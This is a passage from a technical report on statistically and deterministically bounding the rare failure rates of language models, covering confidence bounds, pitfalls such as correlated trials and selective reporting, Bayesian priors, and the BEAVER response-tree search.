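U = k/n + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

After 3,000 clean trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.022, which is 22 times the exact Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.0010. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for the widest spread that results between 0 and 1 can have, which for a yes-or-no outcome occurs when the failure probability p is one half. The exact bound accounts for the smaller spread when p is near 0 and almost every trial has the same result. Hoeffding's inequality also covers graded scores, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1, where the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply.

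The gap widens as the threshold falls, because the exact method needs trials in proportion to 1/t and Hoeffding's in proportion to 1/t². These are the numbers of trials that certify each threshold at 95 percent confidence:

| Threshold t | Exact, no failures | Exact, one failure | Hoeffding, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 150 million |
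| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 15 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

An evaluator who uses Hoeffding's inequality for rare failures will conclude that testing is hopeless at thresholds where an afternoon of computing would do.

### What breaks the guarantee

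The formulas assume independent trials. If an evaluator takes 10 responses to each of 300 prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the 3,000 trials contain only 300 independent results, so the bound is 0.01, not 0.001. If the evaluator instead repeats a single prompt 3,000 times with a fixed random seed, all the responses are identical and the test amounts to one trial, with an upper bound of 0.95.

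Failures can also come in runs, for instance when an assistant goes wrong during a long session and keeps going wrong. If runs average ten failures, observing n consecutive trials without a failure gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate at which runs begin, so p could be as high as about 30/n. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that there are often good reasons to expect correlated results from software, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

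Selective reporting also makes a bound invalid. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system prompt, all with p just above 0.001, on 3,000 trials each, and publishes only a run with no failures. Each version has a 5 percent chance of producing such a run, so the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The same problem arises if the developer discards runs with failures as technical faults and tries again. The bound remains valid if the developer counts every run and divides α by the number of runs. For 20 runs, this changes the bound from 3/n to 6/n, so each run needs only twice as many trials to reach the same bound.

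Repairing a model after a failure produces a different model, which the clean trials before the repair did not test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the repaired system for a long time without failures.

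The oracle's errors directly affect the bound. If the oracle catches only 60 percent of real failures, the bound of 0.0010 from 3,000 clean trials rises to 0.0010/0.6, or about 0.0017. This correction requires knowing the catch rate for the kind of failure in question, which is hard to measure when there are few examples. False alarms can make the bound too high. At the rate used in the first section, one in 10,000, the 3 million trials needed for t = 10⁻⁶ produce about 300 false alarms. People can review those 300 responses, but they can't check the other 2,999,700 for harms that the oracle missed.

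### Stopping when the result looks good

A fixed-size bound holds only if the evaluator chooses n before seeing the results. Suppose the threshold is 0.001, p is just above it, and the evaluator plans to stop as soon as the upper bound falls to the threshold. There is a 5 percent chance that the first 2,995 trials are all clean, in which case the evaluator wrongly certifies the model. If exactly one of them fails, the evaluator continues, because one failure in 4,742 trials would also bring the bound down to the threshold. This adds a 2.6 percent chance of wrongly certifying the model. An evaluator willing to continue through five failures, or about 10,500 trials, has a total chance of almost 13 percent, even though each bound is calculated for a 5 percent risk.

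The harm comes from continuing after a failure. An evaluator who drops the claim at the first failure can stop a clean run after any number of trials n and report 3/n as the upper bound. That bound is still too low only if roughly the first 3/p trials are all clean, where p is the true failure rate.

Anytime-valid bounds, also known as confidence sequences, allow any stopping rule. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a confidence sequence as a family of intervals, one for each number of trials, that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability. The guarantee therefore covers the interval at whatever point the evaluator stops.

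One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting that the failure probability p is not some particular value q. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if p were q. If p is q, the gambler's expected fortune stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the fortune for some q reaches 20, the evaluator can rule out that q at 95 percent confidence, no matter when this happens.

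The width of the bound depends on how the gambler bets:

- Staking everything on every trial being clean gives a fortune of 1/(1 − q)ⁿ after n clean trials. It reaches 20 when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound again. One failure takes the whole fortune, and the gambler can never rule out anything after that.
- Spreading the stake evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1 gives 1/((n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ) after n clean trials. The bound at 3,000 is then 0.0037, but the gambler survives failures.
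- Putting half the money on each strategy gives a bound of 0.0012 after 3,000 clean trials, or 0.0048 if one of them failed.

The mixed strategy needs about 23 percent more trials than the ordinary bound if no failures occur. The extra trials are worthwhile because we can look at the results at any time, though after a failure the bound is about three times looser than the ordinary one. Ray and Thakkar use a more refined sequence that adapts to the spread of the results. They estimate that it needs a small multiple of the usual number of trials, including a correction for keeping many bounds at once.

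### The limits of testing

Long before language models existed, civil aviation commonly required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement isn't excessive, but it is hard to show that a system meets it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a demonstration would take. They considered software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Reliably distinguishing this system from one ten times worse requires observing about three failures, which would take 342 years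 with 10,000 copies.

They also examined two apparent ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they studied, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the probability that they fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities, which is tiny. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others and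 tend to make every version fail. The same objection applies to a language model behind a stack of safety filters. Two filters that each miss one harmful response in a thousand might together miss one in a million if they fail independently, or one in a thousand if they miss the same responses. Establishing the one-in-a-million figure by ordinary testing would take millions of harmful responses.

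Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a month in use and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Language models are closer to this exception than to flight control, because identical copies can be tested in parallel without waiting for users. At 1,000 responses a second, 3 million trials take 50 minutes and 3 billion take 35 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is practical in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

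In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but say that the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle then matters more. They had earlier suggested allowing for such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the test is false. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the oracle cannot detect an important kind of harm, this rule puts the overall failure probability at 0.001 or more, even after 3 billion trials with no observed failures. Claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore requires as much confidence in the oracle as in the model.

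Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required, and that it moves as technology changes. They reject the fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that other authors often attribute to them.

### Using evidence from before the test

An evaluator usually knows something about a model before testing it, but the bounds so far do not use this knowledge. Bayesian statistics expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. Updating the prior with the test results produces a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that p is at most t. People often misread a confidence bound as a statement of this probability.

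Without useful prior knowledge, the Bayesian method barely reduces the number of trials needed. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior probability that p is at most t after n clean trials is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹. Certifying t = 0.001 at 95 percent then takes 2,994 trials instead of 2,995. Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar result for continuous operation. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again, so an even chance of a further billion hours requires a billion clean hours first.

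A stronger prior can save a great deal. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁶, and a developer is 90 percent sure that p is at most 10⁻⁷ but unwilling to say anything more precise. Many priors fit this belief. Conservative Bayesian inference, the approach that Salako and Muhammad develop, uses whichever of them is least favourable to the claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the approach to confidence in a bound on the failure probability. In this example the least favourable prior puts 90 percent of its probability at exactly 10⁻⁷ and 10 percent just above 10⁻⁶. After n clean trials, the probability that p is at most 10⁻⁶ is

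0.9(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ].

This reaches 95 percent after about 830,000 trials, compared with 3 million for the ordinary bound. But the answer depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence:

| Prior confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁷ | Clean trials for 95 percent confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.3 million |
| 90 percent | 830,000 |
| 95 percent | none |

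A developer who starts at 95 percent doesn't need to test, and one who starts at 50 percent would do better with the rule of three.

Littlewood and Strigini object that for demanding targets the claim depends mainly on the prior. In their example, an observer wants to conclude that a system has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. One prior that allows this conclusion already gives the system a 45.8 percent chance before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points. The other priors they tried required an even higher initial probability.

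The prior therefore needs its own evidence, and the obvious source is the record of earlier models made in the same way. If all of n earlier products met a target, and the evaluator starts from ignorance about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The developer's 90 percent thus corresponds to eight earlier models that all had a p of at most 10⁻⁷. Testing just one of them to show this would take 30 million trials without a failure, ten times as many as the ordinary bound requires for the new model. The formula also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which is doubtful after a change of training data or method. A prior is most useful when the evidence for it already exists, for example in the logs of a similar system that has served many users, and when the evaluator publishes the prior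 along with the result.

### Proving most of the input space safe

Mathematical proof can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose an evaluator proves that a program never fails on inputs outside a region R, and that R has probability w. Then p = w × p_R, where p_R is the failure probability for inputs inside R. The evaluator can show that p is at most t by showing that p_R is at most t/w, which takes about 3w/t clean trials drawn from R. If w is at most t, no trials are necessary.

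Ray and Thakkar calculate that for t = 10⁻⁹, sampling alone takes 3 billion clean runs. A proof that covers all but a thousandth of the inputs reduces this to 3 million, and one that covers all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000.

Their tool, DiSE, combines proof and sampling automatically. In one example, a safety monitor always reports "safe" for inputs below 50 and may fail for inputs of 50 or more, depending on a condition too complicated for automated proof. Inputs of 50 or more have a total probability of 0.0057. DiSE runs the program a few times, finds that small inputs all take the same path through the code, and uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to prove that every input below 50 does so. It then samples only from inputs of 50 or more, where each trial is about 175 times as informative. At every step, it chooses more proof or more sampling, whichever is expected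 to reduce uncertainty most for the computation required.

DiSE found the exact failure probability for 59 of 126 small programs from a standard collection. Its intervals were tighter than those of plain sampling on 64 programs and looser on 62, so it is not better in general. It helps when failures are rare and confined to a small part of the input space. On one such program, determining whether the failure rate was above a threshold took about 520 runs with DiSE, while 200,000 runs of plain sampling were not enough when the threshold was close to the true rate. The 10⁻⁹ figures were calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of inputs exactly.

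The same arithmetic works for a single prompt to a language model, with the possible responses in place of the inputs. In the first section, the search of the coding assistant's responses found a failure that has probability 0.0003 and left responses with a total probability of 0.1997 unresolved. If 3,000 draws from the unresolved responses are all clean, their failure probability is at most 0.001 at 95 percent confidence, so p is at most 0.0003 + 0.1997 × 0.001, or just under 0.0005. Together, the search and the clean sample certify the assistant at t = 0.0005, which neither could do alone. At the true p, however, only 22 percent of such 3,000-draw runs are clean.

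Reducing the unresolved mass much further is harder for a language model than for the programs in Ray and Thakkar's tests. Those programs use whole-number arithmetic and have explicit branches, so one proof can resolve every input that follows a given branch. A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to compute each token, and no branch separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Evaluators also do not know the exact distribution of user prompts, so they cannot compute the probability of a region of prompts.

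When the prompt is fixed, the evaluator has access to the probabilities but can infer little about the rest of a response from a safe beginning. Unless the sampling settings exclude some tokens, the model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so a forbidden string can follow almost any unfinished response that has room for it. The evaluator can usually confirm that a response is safe only once it is complete, so they must check the safe responses one by one.

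## Deterministic bounds from searching the possible responses

A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, but it gives almost all of them negligible probability. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) measured how concentrated next-token probabilities are on 153 user-written prompts. For Google's Gemma models, the three most probable tokens together had about 90 percent of the probability on average. A search that starts with the most likely responses can therefore account for much of the probability after checking a tiny share of the responses.

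BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, searches the possible responses to a single prompt to compute deterministic bounds on the failure probability p. They published the first version in December 2025 and the current one in November 2026. Their bounds are on the probability of a safe response, so the bounds below are 1 minus theirs.

### How the search works

BEAVER keeps a tree of token sequences. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. Each node's probability is the chance that the model's response begins with the tokens on the path to that node. A response is complete when it ends with the end token or reaches the length cap.

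The nodes with nothing below them are the leaves, and together they form the frontier. Some leaves are complete responses that the oracle has labelled safe, and some are complete responses that it has labelled failures. All other leaves are unresolved, either because the response is unfinished or because the oracle has not yet labelled it. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with the root as the only leaf. It is unresolved and has probability 1.
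2. Choose the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If the response is unfinished, run the model on it once and replace the leaf with its children, one for each possible next token. This step is called expansion.
4. If the response is complete, apply the oracle and label the leaf safe or failing. This step is called classification and needs no forward pass.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved leaf has a probability above the tolerance, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

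Let S be the total probability of the safe leaves, F that of the failing leaves and R that of the unresolved leaves, which is the unresolved mass. The bounds on p are then

L = F

U = F + R = 1 − S.

The gap between them is R.

In an example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a user asks for a command that shows all files in the current directory, including hidden ones. A response is a failure if it contains "rm", "chmod", which changes access rights, or "/etc/passwd", a file that lists user accounts. The tolerance is 0.08. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, "chmod" and "cat" 0.05 each, and the end token, which would make the response empty, 0.03. These are all the steps:

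| Step | Leaf chosen | Probability | Action | Bounds on p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | ls | 0.60 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | ls -la | 0.36 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | ls -la, complete | 0.30 | classify: safe | 0 to 0.70 |
| 5 | ls, complete | 0.18 | classify: safe | 0 to 0.52 |
| 6 | echo | 0.15 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
| 7 | rm | 0.12 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
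| 8 | echo ~ | 0.10 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
| 9 | rm -rf | 0.10 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
| 10 | echo ~, complete | 0.10 | classify: safe | 0 to 0.42 |
| 11 | rm -rf /home | 0.09 | expand | 0 to 0.42 |
| 12 | rm -rf /home, complete | 0.09 | classify: failure | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The most probable unresolved leaves are now "ls -R" and "ls -la .", at 0.06 each. Both are below the tolerance, so the search stops after eight forward passes with p between 0.09 and 0.42. The gap of 0.33 is the combined probability of eight unresolved leaves. The prompt is open at a failure threshold of t = 0.1, because t lies between the two bounds.

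One of those eight leaves is the unfinished response "chmod". Any response that begins this way will be a failure, but the search in the table applies the oracle only to complete responses. BEAVER can also apply the oracle to unfinished responses. In the example, it would then label "rm" and "chmod" as failures as soon as they appear, which avoids three forward passes and raises the lower bound to 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. This bound certifies the prompt as risky at t = 0.1.

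This shortcut is sound only for rules whose violations later tokens cannot undo. The first version of BEAVER accepted only such rules, and Wadhwa and colleagues' abstract in the ICLR 2026 conference listings still has this restriction. The current version drops it and treats early labelling as optional, so BEAVER can now handle a rule such as "the response must include a warning", which a response may break until a later sentence adds the warning.

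Two of the three oracles in the experiments allow the shortcut. The insecure-code detector looks for patterns that stay in the text once written, so BEAVER can apply it at the end of every line. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues count a response as a failure if any prefix of it reaches the classifier's threshold. This makes violations permanent by definition, but a response then fails even if its later words would have brought the score back down.

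### Why the bounds are sound

The next-token probabilities after an unfinished response add up to 1, so the probabilities of its children add up to its own probability. The same holds for each unfinished child, and so on down the tree. If generation always ends, which a length cap ensures, the probability of an unfinished response is therefore the total probability of the complete responses that begin with it.

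S + F + R is always 1. At the start, R is 1 and S and F are 0. Expanding a leaf splits its probability among its children and leaves R unchanged, and classifying a leaf moves its probability from R to S or F. Every failing response is either already classified as a failing leaf or still counted in R, so p is at least F and at most F + R.

Each classification raises L or lowers U, and no step widens the interval. An evaluator can therefore check the bounds as often as they like and stop at any time, without the correction that a test run needs. The search order and the tolerance affect only the width of the interval and the amount of computation, not soundness.

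The argument treats the model's probabilities as fixed, but in practice they vary slightly. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same run on Qwen3-4B, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities. A likely cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. *LLM-42*, a method for making a model's output repeatable, addresses this problem. Strictly, the bounds hold only for the probabilities that the server returned during the search, and a prompt whose bound is very close to the threshold may get a different verdict in another run.

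### Choosing the most probable leaf

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search of this kind reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. A response never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so if an unfinished response has a probability above the tolerance, all its beginnings do too. A search must expand every such response, because otherwise that response or one of its beginnings would remain an unresolved leaf above the tolerance. BEAVER expands these responses and no others, because it always expands the most probable leaf and stops when that leaf is no longer above the tolerance. In the example, eight unfinished responses have a probability above 0.08, and BEAVER made eight forward passes.

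The same reasoning limits the number of forward passes. The probabilities of responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001. With a cap of 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the search therefore ends in fewer than 32,000 forward passes, regardless of vocabulary size.

The theorem concerns the largest unresolved leaf, but a verdict depends on the bounds, and therefore on the total probability of all unresolved leaves. Suppose one leaf has probability 0.5 and could continue in ten thousand equally likely ways, while another has probability 0.3 and is almost certain to end at the next token. BEAVER expands the first, which does not change the bounds. Expanding the second would let the oracle resolve almost 0.3 of the probability at once. In the first version of the paper, Wadhwa and colleagues say that finding the best choice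 for narrowing the gap between the bounds is intractable in practice, and call their rule a heuristic.

Similarly, in the shell-command example, four of the eight unresolved leaves are complete responses that the search never labelled because they were below the tolerance: the empty response, "echo", "rm" and "rm -rf". Labelling them would take no forward passes and would narrow the interval from 0.09–0.42 to 0.12–0.34.

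Wadhwa and colleagues also tried other rules for choosing a leaf, including one that favours branches near failures already found. On 300 secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B, this rule used an average of 1,472 forward passes per prompt and certified 73 prompts safe, while BEAVER's usual rule used 1,131 and certified 54. The usual rule reached its own final counts with the fewest passes. However, it would have certified only about 59 prompts safe if run to 1,472 passes with a smaller tolerance, based on a rough interpolation from its results at other tolerances. An evaluator who cares more about verdicts than tolerance may therefore do better with a different rule.

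### Probability that the search drops

Adding 150,000 children at every expansion would soon fill a computer's memory with leaves of negligible probability. BEAVER therefore keeps only the most probable next tokens, stopping when they cover 99 percent of the probability or when it has kept 500. This leaves about five children per expansion on average. BEAVER also caps the number of unresolved leaves by dropping the least probable ones.

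The search keeps a running total of the probability it has dropped and counts it as part of the unresolved mass R. The upper bound stays sound because it treats every dropped response as a possible failure. However, the total can only grow, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds can never be smaller than this total. The dropped probability averaged 0.024 on the secure-code prompts and 0.018 on the toxicity prompts, so with these settings, further searching could not bring the average upper bound below about 2 percent.

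Dropping responses had little effect on the verdicts at t = 0.1. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the cap to 1,000 unresolved leaves, the dropped probability for Qwen3-4B on secure code tripled from 0.018 to 0.054, but no more verdicts changed than between two runs with identical settings. The same increase would matter much more at t = 0.01, because a prompt with an upper bound above 0.054 cannot be certified safe at that threshold.

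Gross and colleagues' tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a tree of possible responses to a fixed depth. At each step it follows the most probable tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, such as 80 percent, or reach a set number, such as 15. The remaining probability goes into dead ends. A standard program for checking random systems then computes the chance of reaching, for instance, a text with more male terms than female ones. LLMCHECKER does not add the probability in the dead ends to this result.

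The result is exact for the cut-down tree but only a lower bound for the full model, because text in the dead ends might also have the property. For the opening "The player won because", continued by the model Mistral-7B for five tokens, the lower bound was 0.0365. Keeping 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the total probability in the tree. In that case, the true value could be anywhere from 0.0365 to 0.71.

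The fixed depth also makes the tree large. This tree had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build, although it covered only five tokens. BEAVER's trees for secure code covered up to 32 tokens with about 5,100 nodes on average. The running times are not comparable because the models and hardware differ. The trees differ in size because LLMCHECKER evaluates each token separately, and five fairly likely tokens in a row can make a very unlikely text. BEAVER compares the probabilities of whole sequences, so it runs no forward passes on such a text until it has processed every more probable sequence.

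### What a smaller gap costs

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each task. For secure code and toxicity, they capped responses at 32 tokens, with a tolerance of 0.001 and a limit of 2,500 forward passes. On average, a secure-code prompt took 1,139 forward passes and 133 seconds, and a toxicity prompt took 538 passes and 123 seconds. The largest model needed two Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, and each of the others ran on one. BEAVER handled 32 prompts at a time, so all 300 took less than 25 minutes.

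Running the model took 90 percent of BEAVER's time on secure code. On toxicity, the classifier took 73 percent of the time because BEAVER applied it after every token. The tree needed only about 5 megabytes. Email addresses, which are short and leave a model few choices, took only 19 forward passes on average.

The next table shows the effect of a smaller tolerance for Qwen3-4B. The failure threshold is t = 0.1, and the last two columns are averages over the 300 prompts.

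| Task | Tolerance | Certified risky | Certified safe | Open | Gap | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.01 | 100 | 24 | 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
| Secure code | 0.001 | 104 | 53 | 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| Secure code | 0.0001 | 108 | 93 | 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 48 | 134 | 118 | 0.268 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 53 | 144 | 103 | 0.224 | 561 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 54 | 151 | 95 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

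Each tenfold cut in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many forward passes. Most of the additional certificates are for safety. On secure code, the third row has 69 more prompts certified safe than the first, but only 8 more certified risky. To certify a prompt risky at t = 0.1, the search has to find failures with a total probability of just over 0.1, and a few common failures can be enough, while certifying it safe requires finding safe responses with a total probability of at least 0.9.

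On secure code, each tenfold cut also multiplies the gap by about 0.62. If that rate held, reducing the gap from 0.153 to 0.001 would take about ten more tenfold cuts, to a tolerance near 10⁻¹⁴. Each cut multiplies the number of forward passes by 5.3, so one prompt would need about 10¹¹ passes, or more than ten years at the speed of these experiments. The evaluator would also have to stop dropping probability. This extrapolation is not a finding of the paper, and three points are too few to fix the shape of the curve, so the actual number of passes could be very different. The toxicity results give no reason to expect fewer, since that gap shrank by only 16 percent with the first cut and 21 percent with the second.

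Even a gap of 0.001 would be a thousand times too wide to certify a prompt safe at t = 10⁻⁶. BEAVER's bounds are tight enough to assess failure rates of several percent when answers are short, but not to certify a rate of one in a million when the model spreads its probability over many different answers.

### Why refusals stay open

Suppose that a model always refuses a harmful request, so p is 0, but its refusal has ten points where two wordings, such as "can't" and "cannot", are equally likely. There are then 1,024 possible refusals, each with a probability of 0.00098. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER expands more than a thousand unfinished refusals but stops before it can classify any, so the bounds are still 0 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, it follows every refusal to its end and shows that p is exactly 0. With ten more such choices, there would be over a million refusals, each with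 a probability below 10⁻⁶.

Harmful answers also come in many wordings, but early labelling can classify many of them at once. Refusals can't be labelled early, because a model can refuse and then help anyway. If no single response has probability above q, certifying a prompt safe requires classifying at least (1 − t)/q safe responses one at a time. For q = 10⁻⁶ and t = 0.1, that is 900,000 responses.

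This happens with real models too. When reasoning models had decided to refuse a toxic request, Wadhwa and colleagues could certify the answer that followed as safe in only 1 of 301 cases for one model and 45 of 103 for another. They attribute this to the many ways to phrase a refusal, each with a probability below the tolerance. A high upper bound on such a prompt therefore mostly reflects how varied the model's wording is, and ranking models by their upper bounds would favour one that always refuses in the same words over an equally safe one that varies its wording.

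A search that leaves a wide gap can still shorten a test run, by the calculation in the previous section. Suppose it finds no failures and leaves an unresolved mass of 0.153, the average for secure code at the smallest tolerance. Showing that p is at most 10⁻⁶ at 95 percent confidence then takes about 460,000 clean draws from the unresolved responses, instead of 3 million from the whole model. The evaluator has to keep the dropped branches, not just their total probability, so that the draws can include them.

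### Narrower sampling settings

All these results are for temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. Many deployed models use narrower settings, which make the search easier because they leave fewer likely responses. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated their test of Qwen3-4B under several such settings, with a tolerance of 0.001:

| Sampling settings | Secure code: gap | Secure code: open prompts | Toxicity: gap | Toxicity: open prompts |
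|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing excluded | 0.248 | 144 | 0.224 | 104 |
| Temperature 0.75 | 0.131 | 98 | 0.151 | 85 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.042 | 54 | 0.070 | 53 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 0.011 | 9 | 0.036 | 21 |
| Always the most probable token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The secure-code search in the fourth row also needs only about 305 forward passes per prompt, compared with 1,134 in the first row. In the last row, p is either 0 or 1, and a single pass through the response determines which.

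This is much more promising than the results at temperature 1 for a developer who controls the sampling settings. The average gap of 0.011 is still 11,000 times a threshold of one in a million, though prompts with fewer plausible answers can have much smaller gaps. The bounds also no longer hold if a user can change the settings.

### Where the search does not work

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities after any unfinished response that the search chooses, so someone who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use it. An interface that gives the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens could still support sound bounds in principle, if it also lets the evaluator choose how the response begins. The evaluator would count the probability of all other tokens as unresolved, which would usually widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

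The method also needs short responses. A cap of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, suits the secure-code prompts because each prompt stops just before a line that the benchmark marks as insecure. Most chatbot answers are far longer. If an answer has 100 points where two continuations are equally likely, each version of the answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no feasible search can classify a noticeable share of the versions.

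If a search is capped at 32 tokens and later tokens cannot undo a violation, the lower bound also holds for longer answers, because every failure within the first 32 tokens is also a failure of the full answer. The upper bound holds only for the capped answers, because an answer that is safe for 32 tokens can fail at the 33rd.

Diffusion image generators have no comparable tree. They start from random noise and refine the whole image over many steps. Because the noise is continuous, there is no finite list of next steps whose probabilities could be added up, and any one exact image has a probability of zero. A deterministic bound would require a proof about whole regions of possible noise. Some other image generators do have a tree, because they build a picture one token at a time from a finite vocabulary. But a picture usually takes hundreds of tokens or more, with many plausible choices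 along the way, so a search would leave most of the probability unresolved.

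## Lower bounds that prove a failure can happen

A search can prove that a model can fail even if it leaves most of the probability unresolved. Since p is the total probability of all failing responses, it is at least the probability of any one of them. For example, the coding assistant responds "rm -rf /" with probability 0.0003, so its p is at least 0.0003.

The failing response can come from any source, such as a test run, a search, an altered copy of the model, or a person. The evaluator only has to compute the text's exact probability under the original model. If the oracle labels the text a failure, this probability is a deterministic lower bound on p.

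The probabilities of distinct failing responses add up to a lower bound on the failure probability, with each response counted only once. If later tokens cannot undo a violation, the evaluator can use the probability of the response up to the token that completes the violation, which often gives a much higher bound. Suppose a response completes a forbidden string in its first ten tokens, which have a joint probability of 10⁻⁶, and continues for 50 more tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, but the bound is 10⁻⁶ because every continuation of those ten tokens is a failure. This bound already includes the continuations, so the evaluator must not add their probabilities separately.

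### Red-team successes without a probability

A red-team report usually gives a prompt and the harmful response it drew out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* both point out that such a finding does not establish how often the failure occurs. Unless the sampling settings exclude some tokens, we know before testing that p is above zero for practically every model, so the useful information is how far above zero it is. A report without probabilities does not distinguish a failing response with probability 0.02, which will recur about once in 50 attempts, from one with probability 10⁻¹², which will recur about once in 2,700 years at a million attempts a day.

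The number of attempts can partly substitute for the probability of the response. One failure in 3,000 independent draws on the same prompt gives a 95 percent confidence interval that starts at about 8 × 10⁻⁶. This calculation is impossible if the red-teamer changed the prompt after each attempt or did not count the attempts, but anyone with access to the model can still compute the probability of the response.

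Jones and colleagues give a probability for every prompt they test. One of their substitutes for p is the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which is a sound lower bound on p if the oracle counts every response that begins with that sentence as a failure.

### Why one failing response is seldom enough

Model checking automatically checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property. A single failing run refutes the claim that a system never fails. A claim that it fails with probability at most t is harder to refute, because each failing run may have a tiny probability. The counterexample is then a set of failing runs whose total probability is above t. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) credits this idea to Han and Katoen and shows that the set can be very large. In its example, a system repeats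 a loop and has a small chance of failing each time. If that chance is 0.001, the system is certain to fail eventually, but refuting the claim that it fails with probability at most 0.99 takes more than 4,600 different failing runs.

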